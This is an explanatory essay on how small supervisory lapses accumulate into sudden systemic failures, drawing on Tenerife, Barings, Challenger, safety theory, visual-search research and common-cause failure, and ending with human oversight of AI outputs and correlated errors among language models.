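# How Small Lapses of Supervision Build Up to a Sudden Systemic Failure

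## What does it mean for small lapses of supervision to cause a sudden failure?

Organisations that do dangerous or delicate work have people check it. A second pilot monitors the first, an auditor reviews a trading desk's books, and a pharmacist rechecks a dose. People skip or rush some of these checks every day, nearly always without harm. Since the 1970s, sociologists, psychologists and engineers who study accidents have argued that these lapses can still add up, and that an organisation that has come through many of them may then fail suddenly on a seemingly ordinary day. The argument draws partly on the 1977 runway collision at Tenerife, the deadliest accident in aviation history.

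### The collision at Tenerife

On 27 March 1977 a bomb went off in the passenger terminal at Las Palmas, in the Canary Islands. The airport closed, and much of its incoming traffic had to land at Los Rodeos on the island of Tenerife, including two Boeing 747s, KLM flight 4805 from Amsterdam and Pan American flight 1736 from the United States. *Boeing 747-206B and Boeing 747-121*, a case study from the US Federal Aviation Administration, reconstructs the afternoon from the cockpit recordings and the official inquiry.

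Parked aircraft filled the apron and blocked the parallel taxiway, so departing crews had to taxi along the runway. When Las Palmas reopened, the KLM jet was in Pan Am's way, and its captain then took on 55,500 litres of fuel, which took about half an hour. He was also short of time, because a Dutch law of December 1976 had ended captains' discretion to extend their crews' duty hours and made them liable to prosecution if they exceeded the limit. The limit had become so complicated to calculate that he had to radio Amsterdam to find out how long he had. Meanwhile, low cloud blew across the field and cut visibility on the runway from two or three kilometres to 300 metres in twelve minutes. The centreline lights were out of service, and the controllers could see neither aircraft.

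Shortly before 17:06 the controller read the KLM crew their route clearance, which tells a crew where to fly after take-off but does not permit them to take off. The co-pilot read it back and added that they were "now at take-off". The captain released the brakes while the co-pilot was still talking. The controller took "now at take-off" to mean that the aircraft was in position, answered "Okay" and then told the crew to stand by. At the same moment, the Pan Am crew radioed that they were still taxiing down the runway, and the overlapping transmissions produced a shrill noise in the KLM cockpit. The KLM flight engineer heard enough of the next exchange to ask whether the Pan Am aircraft was clear. "Oh, yes," said the captain, and neither the engineer nor the co-pilot pressed him. Thirteen seconds later the aircraft collided. The crash killed all 248 people on the KLM flight and 335 of the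 396 on the Pan Am flight, 583 in total.

Rudolph and Repenning (2002), in *Disaster Dynamics*, took up an earlier reading of the case by the organisational theorist Karl Weick. They were struck by how ordinary the events were. Crews have a response ready for a diversion, a cloud, a narrow runway or a garbled radio call. On Weick's reading, each one raised the crew's stress and used up a little of their attention, so that they noticed less and spoke less clearly as the afternoon went on. Rudolph and Repenning then built a formal model from the case, in which too many pending interruptions shift an organisation from correcting its problems to making them worse.

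The official finding gives less weight to accumulation. The *Secretary of Aviation Report On Tenerife Crash* (1978), from Spain's Secretary of Civil Aviation, names four acts of the KLM captain as the fundamental cause: he took off without clearance, did not obey the instruction to stand by, did not abandon the takeoff when Pan Am reported being on the runway, and assured his engineer that Pan Am had left it. The report lists the captain's growing tension "as the problems [...] continued to accumulate" only among factors that may explain how so experienced a pilot could do this. It expressly excludes the bomb and the refuelling as direct factors.

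The accumulation story is therefore a plausible interpretation, but nobody measured the crew's stress, and a single case cannot show that two fewer interruptions would have saved them. Three aircraft parked in front of the KLM jet had already left the same crowded apron safely. The sociologist Charles Perrow later complained that accident investigations examine only the systems that failed, and never those with the same characteristics that did not. *Barry Turner*, a retrospective article on another pioneer of the field, reproduces his complaint.

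### Lapses, margins and thresholds

A *supervisory lapse* is a check that was due but that someone skipped, rushed, wrongly passed or did not follow up, usually with no immediate harm. There were few lapses at Tenerife: the captain did not make sure he had take-off clearance, a controller let an ambiguous phrase go by, and a flight engineer asked the right question but accepted a wrong answer. Much else that went wrong, such as the cloud and the dead lights, was load, which makes lapses more likely.

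The collapse of Barings, a London merchant bank, is a purer example. Choo (2008) recounts in *Organizational disasters* that internal auditors reported in mid-1994 that Nick Leeson, the bank's futures trader in Singapore, was in charge of both the trading and the back office, and recommended splitting the two roles. Four of the group's most senior executives saw the report, but by February 1995 nobody had acted on it. Nobody investigated the two formal letters of concern that the Singapore exchange sent in January 1995, and Barings in London kept sending money without knowing what it was for. Losses of about $1 billion from unauthorised trading bankrupted the bank, and a buyer took it over for one pound.

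That was a *systemic failure*, in which a whole system stops working rather than one case, person or component. The term means little unless one says which system failed. Barings stopped working as a bank, but banking continued. At Los Rodeos, the arrangements for keeping aircraft apart on a runway broke down completely, while air travel continued elsewhere.

A *threshold* is a level of accumulated lapses or load at which a small further increase produces a disproportionately large change in outcome. The *safety margin* is the distance between a system's present state and that level. A *tipping point* is a threshold created by feedback, beyond which the system's own response drives it further from its normal state. For example, if a bank's loan officers approve bad loans without proper checks, its capital absorbs the losses up to a certain sum, after which one more bad loan makes it insolvent.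 This threshold is the same whether or not anyone panics. But if nervous depositors withdraw their money, and the withdrawals force the bank to sell assets at a loss, those losses frighten more depositors into withdrawing. This feedback creates a tipping point, which the bank may reach while it still has plenty of capital.

### How lapses can relate to harm

The simplest possibility is that harm grows in proportion to the number of lapses. If one skipped drug check in 200 injures a patient, a hospital that skips 200 checks a month will injure about one patient a month, and one that skips 400 will injure about two. The four-hundredth lapse adds the same risk as the first, so there is no threshold past which harm rises suddenly.

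Harm may also appear only when accumulated lapses pass a fixed limit, as with the bank's capital. The earlier lapses do no visible harm, and the one that crosses the limit seems to cause all the damage, though it was no worse than the ones before it.

With feedback, lapses cause further lapses. A rushed check lets an error through, someone has to take time to fix it, and that person rushes the next check. If ten lapses come from outside the system and each lapse, whatever its source, causes half a further lapse on average, the total settles at 20. If each causes nine-tenths of a further lapse, the total is 100. If each causes one or more, only the system's size limits the total. Rudolph and Repenning had this sort of process in mind when they warned against "proportional logic", the assumption that things get worse only in proportion to the number of interruptions.

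A good enough record of incidents, one that logged lapses as well as injuries, would look different in each case.

| Relation | Harm in the record | Lapses before the failure | When lapses or load fall back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional | Regular small harms, in a steady ratio to lapses | No particular pattern | Harm falls in step |
| Fixed limit | Little or none, then a jump | May rise slowly; no need for any acceleration | Function returns below the limit, unless the damage is permanent |
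| Feedback | Little, then a jump | Come in bursts and speed up, even under steady outside load | Failure can persist at a load the system used to carry |

The last cell describes *hysteresis*: undoing a collapse takes a larger change than the one that caused it.

A sudden disaster is weak evidence of a threshold, because chance can produce the same pattern. Suppose a plant has 100 lapses a year, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of destroying it. The risk is proportional to the number of lapses, yet the plant will most likely run for decades before a disaster destroys it. If the staff double their lapses, the expected time to a disaster falls from 100 years to 50. But the probability of twenty years without a disaster falls only from about 82% to 67%, so an inspector can infer little about the safety margin from a clean twenty-year record.

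### Where the idea comes from

Barry Turner, a British sociologist, described this accumulation in a 1976 paper on three public inquiries and in his book *Man-Made Disasters* (1978). People begin with accepted beliefs about hazards and take precautions based on them. During what he called the incubation period, events that contradict those beliefs accumulate, but people overlook or misunderstand them. A precipitating event then exposes them all at once. The onset of the disaster and the rescue follow, and finally people revise their beliefs. Turner studied 84 British accident inquiry reports, as Choo notes, and repeatedly found the same conditions: mistaken assumptions, information too complicated to handle, unnoticed breaches of precautions, and a reluctance to fear the worst.

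Turner thought that, given such an accumulation, "the nature of the last error is relatively unimportant". The three disasters in his 1976 paper had built up over years, whereas most of the problems at Tenerife arose in one afternoon. He did not say how large an accumulation is enough to cause a disaster. But he doubted that chance alone could cause one, because he thought a small error could produce a large result only through the resources and orderly hierarchy of a large organisation.

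James Reason, a psychologist at Manchester, gave chance a bigger role. *The contribution of latent human failures to the breakdown of complex systems* (Reason, 1990) separated active failures, the errors by pilots and operators that do immediate harm, from latent failures, decisions by designers, managers or maintenance staff whose damage may lie dormant for years. An accident needs several of these failures together, each "necessary but singly insufficient". Reason cited an industry analysis of 180 event reports from nuclear power plants, which identified 387 root causes. Operators had initiated only about 8% of them. The analysts attributed 3% of the human-performance problems to deficient supervision. That share would be larger if it included skipped checks, which were presumably counted under failure to follow procedures (16%).

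Reason's best-known image likens a system's defences to slices of Swiss cheese. *The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents* describes a row of barriers with holes that open and close at random, and a patient is harmed when all the holes happen to line up. In this model, an accident can be sudden without the system crossing any threshold. Reason held that an accident becomes more likely as latent failures accumulate. That likelihood need not jump at any point, although it can rise steeply when several layers worsen together. He wrote that his earlier metaphor, which compared latent failures to germs resident in a body, was "far from being a workable theory" and would fail if people could identify the germs only after the patient had died.

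Perrow's *Normal Accidents* (1984), which grew out of work on the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, explains accidents by two properties of a system. Interactive complexity means that failures in separate parts can combine in ways that neither designers nor operators foresaw. Tight coupling means that trouble in one part reaches the next before anyone has time to step in. Perrow argued that some accidents are inevitable, and in that sense normal, in a system with both properties. Choo's counter-example is a large university, which is complex but loosely coupled, so staff can reschedule classes after a strike.

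Unlike Turner's account, Perrow's does not require small faults to accumulate over a long incubation period. Two or three on the same morning are enough to cause an accident if they interact and the coupling is tight enough for a *cascade*, in which each failure makes further failures more likely. Perrow attributed only "a substantial minority" of accidents to interacting small failures, and the majority to one major, preventable failure.

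A group at Berkeley answered him by studying organisations that should have been failing but were not. Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts (1987), in *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization*, reported on flight operations aboard US Navy aircraft carriers. Psych Safety's *Working in Practice But Not in Theory*, a summary of a 1991 paper from the same group, adds air traffic control and a Californian electricity grid. The high-reliability school, as it became known, credited the people and their habits: they are preoccupied with failure, distrust simple explanations, stay close to the actual work, prepare to recover from mistakes, and defer to whoever knows most. Flight Safety Australia's *Safety in mind* reports that 776 navy aircraft were destroyed in 1954 and seven in 2015, though better aircraft and a different fleet must account for some of that drop. *Organizing for Reliability*,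 a later book from this line of research, concedes that the original studies covered subunits, which did not necessarily represent the whole organisation.

The most useful criticism of both camps came from engineers. In *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2009) point out that Perrow sorted whole industries by coupling and complexity without defining either carefully, and that accident rates do not fit his chart. He put nuclear weapons in the most dangerous corner, yet none has ever detonated by accident. The Berkeley group made a similar mistake when they called air traffic control tightly coupled. Engineers had deliberately made it loosely coupled, with separate sectors, limited handovers and enough space between aircraft for a controller to correct a mistake before it matters. Leveson and colleagues have a strong case on air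 traffic control. If they are right overall, the safety margin depends largely on how people design the system, and people can also use that margin up.

They agree with Perrow on one point, that spare parts and duplicate checks can contribute to accidents. Managers let the space shuttle *Challenger* launch in cold weather in 1986 partly because each joint had a second O-ring behind the first. When the first ring failed, it led the second to fail. Engineers use the term *common-cause failure* when several checks fail at once for the same reason, and a duplicate does not protect against it.

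### When an AI system takes part in the checking

Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, use "supervision" to cover both control and oversight. Control acts before or during operation to prevent a failure. Oversight mostly happens afterwards, or at the level of policy, and finds and repairs what went wrong. *AI-assisted oversight*, in a broad sense that includes some of both, is supervision in which an AI system helps a person to check, or a person checks an AI system's output, while the person or the institution remains accountable.

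A radiologist who reads scans alongside a model works in the first way. She examines the image, the model marks the areas it scores as suspicious, and she signs the report. An analyst on a bank's anti-money-laundering team works in the second way. A model scores the day's transactions and ranks the alerts, and he goes down the list, closing some alerts and passing others on for investigation.

The radiologist is supposed to do a full reading, so she lapses if she looks only where the model has put a mark. The analyst lapses if he closes the fortieth alert of the morning based on its score alone, without opening the file. Both would be cases of *automation bias*, the tendency to accept an automated recommendation without enough independent scrutiny. The analyst's bank is also exposed to criminal transactions that the model scores too low to raise an alert. The analyst never sees these, and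 the lapse belongs to whoever should have been testing the model. Such a blind spot is also a common cause in the engineers' sense, since it affects every analyst on the team and every other bank that uses the same model.

The line between the two arrangements is easy to cross. Manheim and Homewood describe a range that runs from a person who always makes the substantive decisions, with the AI system as support, to a person who watches passively and steps in when needed. They are more critical of a separate case, in which a person's job is to approve a decision the computer has already made. In their view, this gives an automated process only the appearance of oversight. A radiologist with a long enough worklist can drift from making the decisions towards watching passively without any change in the written procedure. The records may not show the change either, because a scan she read in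 full and one where she glanced at the marks can both end in the same signed report.

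## Why do small lapses accumulate without being noticed?

Lapses go unnoticed partly because of records like the radiologist's, but better records would not be enough. In the best-known case, engineers saw the warning sign, recorded it, discussed it at length and carried on.

### How a warning becomes normal

The space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Hot gas had escaped past the rubber O-rings that sealed a joint in one of the booster rockets. Engineers had been finding gas damage on O-rings from earlier flights since 1981. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission that investigated the accident, said NASA's decision to keep flying was like Russian roulette.

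The sociologist Diane Vaughan disagreed in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), finding no gamble or misconduct. She writes that engineering analysis and the success of later missions had convinced both engineers and managers that it was safe to fly (passage reproduced in Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision*).

In Vaughan's account, the same five steps kept recurring: a sign of danger appeared, such as erosion on a ring from a recovered booster; officials formally acknowledged it as a possible hazard; engineers reviewed the evidence; officials formally accepted the risk; and the shuttle flew. When it came back safely, the damage they had accepted became the baseline for the next review. If the next ring was slightly worse, they compared it with the last one rather than with the designers' original expectations. They also made repairs, and Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger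 Disaster Became a Case Study* describes one, a heat-resistant putty used as an extra sealant. Because the shuttle kept returning, the repairs seemed to work. Vaughan called this process the *normalisation of deviance*.

The lapse in this story was a check wrongly passed, against a standard that had slipped a little each time. Every review took place, so an auditor who counted missed reviews would have found nothing wrong.

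The erosion was also only one of many anomalies. Vaughan's later chapter *System Effects* points out that NASA treated the shuttle as operational when it was experimental, and that many of its parts showed anomalies on every mission. Neither the O-rings nor the foam debris that led to the loss of *Columbia* in 2003 stood out as a danger signal at the time. Danger signals were missed before both accidents, which supports Vaughan. But if there were anomalies on every mission, engineers must have accepted a great many that never destroyed anything, so the two accidents don't show how often a normalised deviation ends in disaster.

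### How little a clean record proves

NASA's engineers took comfort from safe returns, and a simple calculation shows how much comfort a safe record justifies. Suppose a hospital's pharmacists have skipped 1,000 double-checks without harming a patient. If each skip independently harms a patient with probability p, the chance of no harm in 1,000 skips is (1 − p)^1000, which is about 5% when p = 0.3%. A higher p makes that chance smaller, so at 95% confidence the record is compatible with any rate of harm up to about 0.3% per skip.

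Statisticians call the shortcut the *rule of three*. If there are no failures in n trials, the upper limit on the failure rate is roughly 3/n, because e^−3 is about 0.05. At that limit, the pharmacists should expect to harm three patients in their next 1,000 skips. They would need about 30,000 harmless skips to show that the rate was below 1 in 10,000.

Before *Challenger*, the shuttle had flown 24 times without losing a crew. The upper 95% confidence limit on the chance of a loss was therefore about 12% per flight, or roughly one loss in every eight or nine flights. The true rate was probably much lower, since NASA eventually lost two shuttles in 135 flights, but 24 safe flights were too few to show that.

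All of this assumes that the trials are alike and that the system has not changed. *Challenger* took off on a colder morning than any earlier shuttle. According to Columbia Magazine, engineers warned about the cold but did not have enough data to persuade the managers. Similarly, the pharmacists may have built up their record while a ward nurse was rechecking every dose. If the hospital then gives the nurse other work, the old record no longer shows how safe the hospital is.

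### Drift towards the boundary

Vaughan explains why people come to accept a deviation. Jens Rasmussen, a Danish engineer who spent decades studying industrial safety, tried to explain why deviations keep going in the same direction. In *Risk management in a dynamic society*, Rasmussen (1997) described everyday work as movement within three boundaries. The organisation goes broke past one, the workload becomes more than staff will bear past another, and the third is the boundary of safe performance.

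No procedure covers every detail of a job, so people try out small variations in how they do it. Rasmussen compared these variations to the Brownian motion of molecules in a gas. On their own, they would go in all directions and roughly cancel out. But managers push work away from the economic boundary, and staff move it away from the workload boundary by looking for easier ways to do it. Both pressures move the work towards the third boundary. Safety campaigns push the other way, but Rasmussen thought they work only while someone keeps them up.

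A nurse who signs for two double-checks at once might save five minutes on every round. She can see the time she saves but not the part of the safety margin she gives up, because the hospital has other defences behind hers. Rasmussen thought this was a basic problem with layered defences, because breaching one of them "has no immediate, visible effect". He added that how much one person can safely neglect depends on what other people, perhaps in other departments, have already neglected.

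Rasmussen's main example is the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise*, which capsized outside Zeebrugge in 1987 after leaving port with its bow doors open. He traced the capsizing to decisions across the business. The shipyard had added equipment, truck companies overloaded their trucks, and the ferry carried too many passengers, all of which affected its stability. Operations managers put the crew under time pressure and moved the ship to a port where the berth required a different docking procedure. Each of these decision-makers was trying to run one part of the business cheaply, and none could easily see the whole operation.

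Rasmussen concluded that such accidents are not coincidences of independent failures. He thought that if someone had prevented the final error at Zeebrugge, another would very likely have set off the accident later. This is a stronger claim than Reason's, in which holes in the defences happen to line up, because Rasmussen held that the same commercial pressure opens all the holes at once.

The evidence for this drift is limited and comes largely from court reports and accident investigations, so Perrow's complaint about ignoring the systems that did not fail applies here too. *Modeling Rasmussen's Dynamic Modeling Problem* describes a computer simulation that reproduces the drift, but this shows only that the pressures Rasmussen described would be enough to cause it. His claim that practically nobody follows rules to the letter is better supported, since civil servants can strike by "working-according-to-rules".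 But this makes drift hard to measure. If people bend rules everywhere, including in safe organisations, an inspector who finds bent rules cannot tell from them how close the boundary is.

### Rare errors are easy to miss

A checker who follows the procedure and is under no pressure to save time can also miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) demonstrated this in the laboratory in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*. Twelve observers searched cluttered displays, somewhat like airport baggage scans, reported whether a target was present, and received feedback on their answers. They missed 7% of targets when half of the displays contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did. After a long run of displays without a target, they gave up in less time than it takes, on average, to find one.

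In *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* (2007), Fleck and Mitroff suspected that the observers had often seen the target but had already pressed the wrong key. They asked twenty people to look for tools among toys, fruit, clothing and birds, and let half of them press a key to reverse their previous answer.

| Share of displays with a target | Missed, Wolfe and colleagues | Missed, Fleck and Mitroff, no correction | Missed, Fleck and Mitroff, with correction |
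|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 7% | 10% | 4% |
| 10% | 16% | 19% | 10% |
| 1% (Wolfe) or 2% (Fleck and Mitroff) | 30% | 31% | 10% |

The middle column closely replicates the original result. The last column suggested that the problem might be confined to people who answer too fast. Fleck and Mitroff doubted that the problem affected radiologists, who spend 30 to 90 seconds on an X-ray, while their own observers took less than three seconds.

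Later work has mostly contradicted them. In three experiments with realistic X-ray images of luggage, the effect persisted even when people could correct their answers. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, also found it among expert radiologists in a working clinic. Over nine months they slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into a hospital screening service's normal workflow, slowly enough that cancer remained rare. Six radiologists later read all 100 in a session where half the cases were cancers. The clinic's readers missed 30% of the cancers, against 12% in the special session, according to the trade report *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases*. Some of that gap may exist because people try harder when they know they are reading cases for a study.

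The effect seems to get worse as targets become even rarer. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports that players of an airport-screening game found 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time.

Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*. They found that when targets are rare, people demand much more evidence before saying that one is there, an effect of about 1.8 standard deviations. Rarity had no reliable effect on people's ability to tell targets from clutter, and professionals did not differ reliably from novices. The checker therefore keeps her skill but learns that "nothing here" is nearly always the right answer. In North American breast screening, it is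 right for all but three or four women in every thousand (*Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*).

The real effect may be smaller than 1.8 standard deviations. The largest shifts came from small studies, a common sign of publication bias, and fewer than half of the roughly 140 eligible comparisons had usable data. Observers who were told after every trial whether they were right also shifted further than those who were not. Few supervisors get such feedback, so laboratory experiments that provide it probably overstate the shift at work. The shift was roughly proportional to the fall in prevalence, so this mechanism weakens checking gradually and does not by itself produce a threshold.

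### Why a better AI is harder to supervise

When an AI system makes fewer errors, its supervisor has rarer targets to find. Suppose, for illustration, that the miss rates of Wolfe and colleagues apply to an analyst who reviews 10,000 outputs of an AI model. If 10% of the outputs are wrong, she misses 160 of the 1,000 errors. If the developers then improve the model until only 1% are wrong, she misses 30 of the 100 errors.

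Customers are better off, since 30 mistakes reach them instead of 160. But while the model has become ten times more accurate, the model and analyst together have improved only about fivefold. An institution that assumes the analyst still catches 84% of errors, when she now catches 70%, will overestimate its safety margin.

The problem gets worse if the model deteriorates. If an update puts the error rate back up to 10% and the analyst keeps searching as if errors were rare, she will miss 300 of the next 1,000 errors, nearly twice as many as before the model improved. She may also be slow to notice the change. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, an experiment with 48 participants, only 12.5% reported noticing that an AI system was becoming less reliable, and 37.5% did so when asked directly.

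People can miss large mistakes as well as small ones. *Putting a human in the loop* describes an experiment in which people could adjust an algorithm's predictions of how well others had performed. They adjusted 64% of the predictions with smaller errors and 60% of those with the largest, and when they made an adjustment, they corrected the largest errors by less.

The arithmetic above requires only that supervisors catch a smaller share of errors as errors become rarer. It doesn't imply that people trust a good machine too much, or that AI assistance makes them worse at searching. *Transparent systems, opaque results* summarises research in which people relied more on automation as it became more reliable, but by less than the improvement justified. *Effects of machine learning errors on human decision-making* reports that simulated AI markings helped people find hidden letters even when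 only half of the markings were correct. Laboratory search tasks can't settle how far the share of caught errors falls when the checker is a clinician or a bank analyst.

### When someone else is checking too

Adding a second checker has not worked well as a remedy in the laboratory. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that Wolfe and colleagues later tried seven ways of improving the search for rare targets, and that having two people search together was among those that failed. The one that worked, short bursts of frequent targets with feedback, also increased false alarms.

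The political scientist Scott Sagan worried more generally about extra checkers. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, experts urged Congress to put more guards at American nuclear plants. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), Sagan argued that more guards could make the plants less secure. The new guards might share a weakness with the existing ones, which is another example of common-cause failure. Managers who felt safer might take more risks. Each guard might also make less effort because others were on duty, which Sagan called social shirking.

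Even a checker who isn't lazy may have reason to skip a check if someone else is also checking. Suppose that one prescription in 1,000 contains an error that would cost $20,000, and that a careful check takes $2 of a pharmacist's time and catches 95% of errors. If she is the only checker, each check saves $19 on average, well above the $2 it costs. If a colleague will check the same prescription just as carefully, her check matters only for the one error in twenty that he would miss, so it saves about 95 cents on average, less than it costs. But he can make the same calculation about her, and if both act on it, neither will check the prescription.

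People usually reduce their effort rather than stop checking, and two careless checkers can still catch more errors than one careful one. If a single pharmacist misses 5% of errors, two working independently do worse only if each misses more than about 22%, because 0.22 × 0.22 is about 0.05. Below that rate, the second check still helps the hospital, though much less than it would if both pharmacists were careful and together missed only 0.25%. Their carelessness is hard to see from outside because each catches most of the errors the other misses.

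There is little direct evidence on how often this happens in security work. *How a System Backfires* (Ghaffarzadegan, 2008) simulated adding guards to a generic security system, and the results supported two of Sagan's three mechanisms. In *Thinking About How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, Bunn suggested other ways a larger force could backfire, for instance if guards stopped feeling like valued members of a team. But he also noted, as Sagan had acknowledged, that such arguments show only that the size of a guard force needs careful thought, not that more guards would bring no substantial benefit.

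### "My lapse makes no difference"

The pharmacist who relies on her colleague may have the broader excuse that one more skipped check will not bring down the hospital. This is nearly always true, but whether it excuses her depends on what happens in the rare case when it is false.

A lapse is open until someone corrects it. Suppose that a system fails when its open lapses reach a threshold, that this threshold is equally likely to be any number from 1 to 1,000, and that the failure costs $100 million. Before any lapses have occurred, each of the 1,000 possible lapses has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being the one that causes the failure. The expected cost of a lapse is therefore $100 million divided by 1,000, or $100,000. That is far more than the ten minutes saved by skipping a check are worth, even though the skip triggers nothing 999 times out of 1,000.

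The philosopher Shelly Kagan gave an argument of this form in "Do I Make a Difference?" (2011). One of his examples is a butcher who orders chickens in batches of 25. Most customers who buy a chicken have no effect on the next order, but one in 25 triggers an order for 25 more. On average, each purchase leads to one more chicken, just as if the butcher replaced them one at a time.

In this model, the next lapse becomes riskier even while the record stays clean. If 900 lapses are open and the system still works, the threshold must lie between 901 and 1,000, so the next lapse has a 1 in 100 chance of crossing it and an expected cost of $1 million. In the pharmacists' case, by contrast, each harmless skip was slightly more evidence, under the rule of three, that skipping was safe. The two cases differ in whether the risks are separate or accumulate, and people usually cannot tell which from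 an uneventful record.

In a 2019 paper on what he called the inefficacy objection, the philosopher Mark Budolfson replied that real systems differ from Kagan's butcher. Supply chains contain waste, spare stock and rough forecasts, which absorb a single purchase long before it could change how many animals a farm raises. The chance that one act matters may therefore be far smaller than one divided by the batch size, and its expected effect far smaller than the average effect.

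Supervision has buffers too. A hospital might clear its open lapses every Friday, never let them exceed 50, and know that it can function with 500. One more lapse on a Tuesday then has almost no chance of causing a collapse. If the chance is one in a million rather than one in a thousand, the expected cost falls from $100,000 to $100. Kagan's figure depends on nobody knowing where the threshold lies, but here the manager knows the limit and keeps the count well below it.

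Budolfson's reply is right about a hospital like that, but it helps the pharmacist only if she has good reason to think she works in one. A year without incidents is not a good reason, and if Rasmussen is correct, the Friday clear-up is the sort of task that staff will start to skip when they are busy.

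## What happens when several checks each get slightly worse?

A hospital too busy for its Friday clear-up is probably rushing its other checks too. Each may get only slightly worse. The effect on patients depends on how the checks combine, above all on whether they tend to miss the same errors.

### Multiplying the miss rates

Suppose a wrong prescription has to get past the doctor's software, two pharmacists and a nurse, and each misses 5% of the errors that reach it. Out of every million errors, 50,000 get past the software, 2,500 past the first pharmacist, 125 past the second, and 6.25 on average past the nurse. In general, the chance that an error passes n checks is the product of their miss rates:

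P(error passes) = m₁ × m₂ × … × mₙ

Multiplying the miss rates is correct only if the checks are independent, meaning the nurse is no more likely to miss an error the pharmacists missed than any other error. The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Procedures for Treating Common Cause Failures in Safety and Reliability Studies* (1989) defines independence by the same product. The rule also applies to Reason's layers of defence if their holes open independently.

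If all four checks slip until each misses 20% of errors, together they let through 1,600 errors in a million, 256 times as many as before. Each check still catches four errors out of five, and an auditor who tested only one of them would find that its misses had risen fourfold.

The growth is steep but smooth, so multiplication alone creates no threshold. About 1,300 errors get through at a miss rate of 19%, 1,600 at 20%, and about 1,950 at 21%. The proportional increase also shrinks as the checks get worse. Going from 5% to 6% doubles the number of errors that get through, while going from 20% to 21% adds only about a fifth.

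### When a fixed number of lapses is too many

A threshold does appear if a system can absorb only a certain number of lapses at once. Suppose a hospital schedules 100 checks a day, a duty team can make up for as many as 20 missed ones, and the day's work breaks down if more than 20 are missed. Reliability engineers call this a *k-out-of-n* system because it works if at least k of its n parts do (here 80 of 100). If each check lapses independently with probability p, the chance of a breakdown is the sum of the binomial probabilities of 21 to 100 lapses.

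| Chance that each check lapses | Chance that more than 20 of 100 lapse |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.1% |
| 15% | 7% |
| 20% | 44% |
| 25% | 85% |
| 30% | 98% |

At a lapse rate of 10%, the number of lapses is nearly always between 4 and 16, so the duty team can cope. At 20%, the average day is at the limit. Larger systems have a sharper threshold, because chance variation is smaller relative to the total. With 10,000 checks and a limit of 2,000 lapses, the system breaks down on about 0.5% of days at a lapse rate of 19% and on more than 99% of days at 21%.

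In this model, no lapse causes another. The model adds chance to the fixed limit described in the first section, and breakdowns become rare again if the lapse rate falls back to 10%. The hospital has a breakdown about every three years at a lapse rate of 10%, and about two a month at 15%. The staff would surely notice that increase, which gives them some warning. The warning is useless if the first breakdown destroys the system, or if the lapse rate jumps from 10% to 25% in a week.

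### A cause that all the checks share

Both calculations assume independent checks, and real checks seldom are. The usual correction is the *beta-factor model*, which K. N. Fleming introduced in 1975 and which Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, describe as perhaps the most common approach across industries. It divides each component's failures into two parts. A fraction β comes from a shared cause that disables every component at once, and the rest occur independently. For n checks with the same miss rate m, the chance that all of them miss an error is approximately

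P(error passes) ≈ βm + [(1 − β)m]ⁿ

If the four checks each miss 5% of errors, and a tenth of those misses come from a shared cause, such as a wrong dose in a drug database that all four use, then the shared cause alone lets through 0.5% of errors, or 5,000 in a million. Independent misses let through about four more. The total is about 800 times what the product rule predicts.

| Miss rate of each check | Errors per million that pass, independent checks | Errors per million that pass, a tenth of misses shared |
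|---|---|---|
| 5% | 6 | 5,000 |
| 10% | 100 | 10,100 |
| 15% | 510 | 15,300 |
| 20% | 1,600 | 21,000 |

A fifth check would hardly help the hospital, because it would remove only the four or so independent misses in a million. With a shared cause, raising the miss rate from 5% to 20% increases the last column about fourfold. The 256-fold increase applies only if the checks fail independently. The larger danger may be that independent checks come to share a cause of failure. If four independent checkers all start to rely on the same database, the hospital can go from 6 errors in a million to 5,000, even though none of the checkers misses a larger share of errors than before.

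A beta of one-tenth is at the high end for hardware. According to Rausand and Lundteigen, a checklist in the international standard IEC 61508 gives values of 1% to 10% for sensors and for final elements such as valves, though they find its scores somewhat arbitrary. These values were not derived for pharmacists. The model is also crude because it assumes that a shared cause always disables every component. A wrong database entry, for example, might fool three checkers but not the fourth.

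Shared causes blur the threshold in the 100-check hospital as well. Suppose a staff shortage on one day in 20 raises every check's lapse probability to 30%, and on other days it is 9%. The average is still about 10%, and a hospital with independent checks and that average would break down on about 0.1% of days. This hospital breaks down on nearly every short-staffed day, or about 5% of all days, and a manager who watched only the monthly average would see nothing wrong. Shared causes can also make breakdowns less frequent. If the lapse probability is 10% on half of all days and 40% on the other half, the average is 25%. With independent checks, the hospital would break down on 85% of days, but with the shared cause it does so on only about half. Adding more checks does not sharpen the threshold, because the same shortage affects all of them.

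### Do AI checkers make the same mistakes?

Rausand and Lundteigen list shared design, software and procedures among the features that expose several components to one cause of failure. Institutions that use the same AI model share its blind spots. It is less clear whether different models have the same blind spots.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared language models' answers to multiple-choice questions on two public leaderboards, HuggingFace's (349 models, 12,032 questions) and Stanford's Helm (71 models, 14,042 questions). When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time on HuggingFace and 60% on Helm. If they had picked wrong answers at random, they would have agreed about 13% and 33% of the time. Agreement was higher between models from the same company, and between more accurate models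 even when their companies and architectures differed.

Agreement can be higher still in a specialised field. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that failed a question chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although 98.4% of the questions had a correct answer from at least one model.

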